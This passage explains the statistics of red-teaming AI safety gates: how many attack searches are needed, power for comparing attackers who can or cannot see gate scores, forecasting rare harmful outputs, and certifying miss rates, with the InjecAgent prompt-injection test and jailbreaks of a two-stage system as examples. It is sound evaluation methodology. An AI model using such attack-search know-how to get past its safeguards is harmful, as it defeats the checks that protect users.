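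Testers can avoid guessing about this by treating a whole search as one trial. If 300 independent searches of 500 queries each all fail, at most about 1% of such searches would succeed. The 150,000 queries would cost about $6 at Jev's price if each were a thousand tokens long. Generating the attacks and grading the answers would cost more.

The number of independent trials can be much smaller than the number of inputs. In the InjecAgent test, Jev never chose the attacker's tool in 510 cases with the stronger embedded instruction. If those were independent trials, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.6%. But the cases combined only 30 attacker goals with 17 user tasks. If only the goals counted as independent, the upper bound would be 9.5%. Wu and Lim accounted for this overlap by resampling whole goals and whole tasks to calculate their confidence intervals.

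Comparing the two arms also takes more cases than it might seem. Suppose a search succeeds on 10% of requests without scores and 20% with them. The usual standards are a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. They require

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.1\times0.9+0.2\times0.8)}{(0.2-0.1)^2} \approx 196$$

requests in each arm. With 50 per arm, the chance of detecting this difference is only about 29%, so the searches on Jev and GPT-6 Astra could not settle whether scores help. A test of that size can reliably detect only something like a rise from 10% to 32%.

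Using the same requests in both arms can reduce the number needed. If 12% of requests get past the gate only in the search with scores and 2% only in the search without them, about 110 requests are enough, provided that the analysis compares the two results for each request.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A service may receive far more requests than anyone can test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from a small test. A request that a model almost always refuses may still have a small chance of getting the harmful answer. They call this chance the request's *elicitation probability*, measure it for every request in the test, and estimate how the highest values should rise as the number of requests grows.

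Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that one request in *n* reaches. For the most dangerous requests, the method assumes that

$$-\log Q(n) = K\,n^{-c}$$

where *K* and *c* are positive constants. The theory behind this concerns the largest values in big samples, and the team estimates the constants from the ten highest probabilities in the test.

Suppose one request in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The tenfold increase in requests multiplies the exponent by two thirds, from −6 to −4. At the same rate, two more tenfold increases bring it to −2.67 and then −1.78, so the worst of 100,000 requests should have an elicitation probability of about 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or 1.7%, even though the test of 1,000 requests may not have produced a single harmful answer.

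Jones and colleagues used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. For specific harmful answers, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasting too low is the more dangerous error, and a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the test results did so 72% of the time. In a smaller experiment that sampled complete answers, 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

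The forecasts assume that requests in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the test. In the misuse experiments, a language model wrote all the requests from the same instructions, so the assumption held by design. An attacker who learns from each refusal breaks it, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge. An operator can use a forecast to judge what to expect as ordinary misuse grows, but a dedicated attacker may find the weakness much sooner than forecast.

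Testers may be able to make similar forecasts for a gate that reports scores. They could record how close each blocked attack came to the threshold and extrapolate from the closest ones, instead of waiting for an attack to pass. The experiments covered language models' answers and choices, not gates, so testers would first have to check that the scores closest to the threshold follow a predictable pattern. Rounding scores to steps of 0.01 would hide much of that pattern for rare harms.

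*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that direct sampling usually gives a lower bound of zero when harmful answers are very rare, so it cannot distinguish a rare failure from an impossible one.

One remedy is to sample from a second model that produces harmful answers more often, and then correct for the difference. Suppose 10% of the second model's answers are harmful, and the real model is 10,000 times less likely to give each of those answers. The real model's rate is then 1 in 100,000. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses this kind of correction, but only for single questions and models that don't reason before answering. Extending it to conversations would require a model of how users respond, which is the hardest part to get right when the user is an adaptive attacker.

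### What a certificate covers

*Statistical certification* puts a confidence interval around the failure rate for inputs drawn by a stated rule. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues applied it to whole conversations in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (2025). For each harmful goal, they collected 100 related questions and linked those with similar meanings. They then drew 50 sequences of questions under each of several rules, put them to a language model, and had GPT-4o judge whether any reply revealed the harmful information.

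The rule makes a large difference. These are the results for Claude Sonnet 4 on cybercrime, with the median lower and upper 95% bounds across goals:

| How the questions were chosen | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| At random, sometimes with a jailbreak text added | 2.8% to 20.5% |
| Along a chain of related questions | 12.3% to 37.1% |
| Along a chain that ends close to the harmful goal | 19.5% to 46.7% |
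| Moving towards the goal after an answer, away after a refusal | 19.5% to 46.7% |

The last rule adapts to the model's replies, so certification can cover an adaptive attacker if testers specify the attacker's strategy in advance. The guarantee then applies only to that strategy. It also relies on GPT-4o's judgements, and 50 conversations give wide intervals. Even with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 7.1%.

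A developer can also certify a gate's miss rate while choosing among versions of it. Jawad and colleagues generated 20 sets of instructions for a gate, tested them on attacks not used to write them, and kept only those whose miss rate was certifiably below a target. Testing 20 candidates makes it more likely that one will pass by luck, so they divided the allowed chance of a false certification among the candidates. To certify a miss rate below 10% with 90% confidence, a single candidate would have to stop 22 attacks out of 22, while each of 20 candidates would have to stop 51 out of 51.

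Every certified gate stayed within its target miss rate on a further set of unused data. But gates with stricter targets could pass far fewer harmless inputs. In one case, a gate certified for a 10% miss rate passed only 58% of them, while one certified for 30% passed 86%.

The calculation assumes that future attacks come from the same distribution as the test attacks, so it doesn't cover attackers who adapt. The good result after 100 tries came from a separate experiment and isn't part of the guarantee. The same kind of certification is easier for a harm estimator with a continuous score, because the operator only has to choose a threshold instead of searching through possible instructions.

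### Evidence for a claim of robustness

A reviewer can ask for different evidence depending on what a developer claims:

| Claim | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| "No attack succeeded" | The number of searches, the queries and hours in each, what the attackers could see, and a weaker gate that the same searches did break |
| "The attack success rate is 2%" | The counts behind it, the results without attack on harmful and harmless inputs, and the pass rate on plain repeats |
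| "Showing scores doesn't help attackers" | Two arms with equal budgets and about 200 cases each, or a paired test with similar power |
| "The requests that passed were harmless" | The model's answers, graded by people who know the subject |
| "Failures will be rarer than one in a million" | The test inputs, how the testers drew them, and a comparison of earlier forecasts with later results |
| "We certify a miss rate below 10%" | The sampling rule, the number of candidates, the confidence level and the exact version |

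Testing a weaker gate is important because a search that finds nothing may have missed attacks that work. Testers could raise the gate's blocking threshold until some attacks should pass, then check that the search finds them. The reviewer should also ask who did the testing, since outside experts found universal jailbreaks in Anthropic's two-stage system but bounty participants found none.

The operator needs to repeat the test after changing the model, its instructions or the threshold, and when new kinds of attack appear. A developer could state an acceptable result like this: "In 300 independent searches of 500 queries each against this version, with scores visible, none produced a confirmed harmful answer." A reviewer can calculate from this that up to about 1% of such searches might still succeed, then decide whether that rate is low enough for the harm in question.
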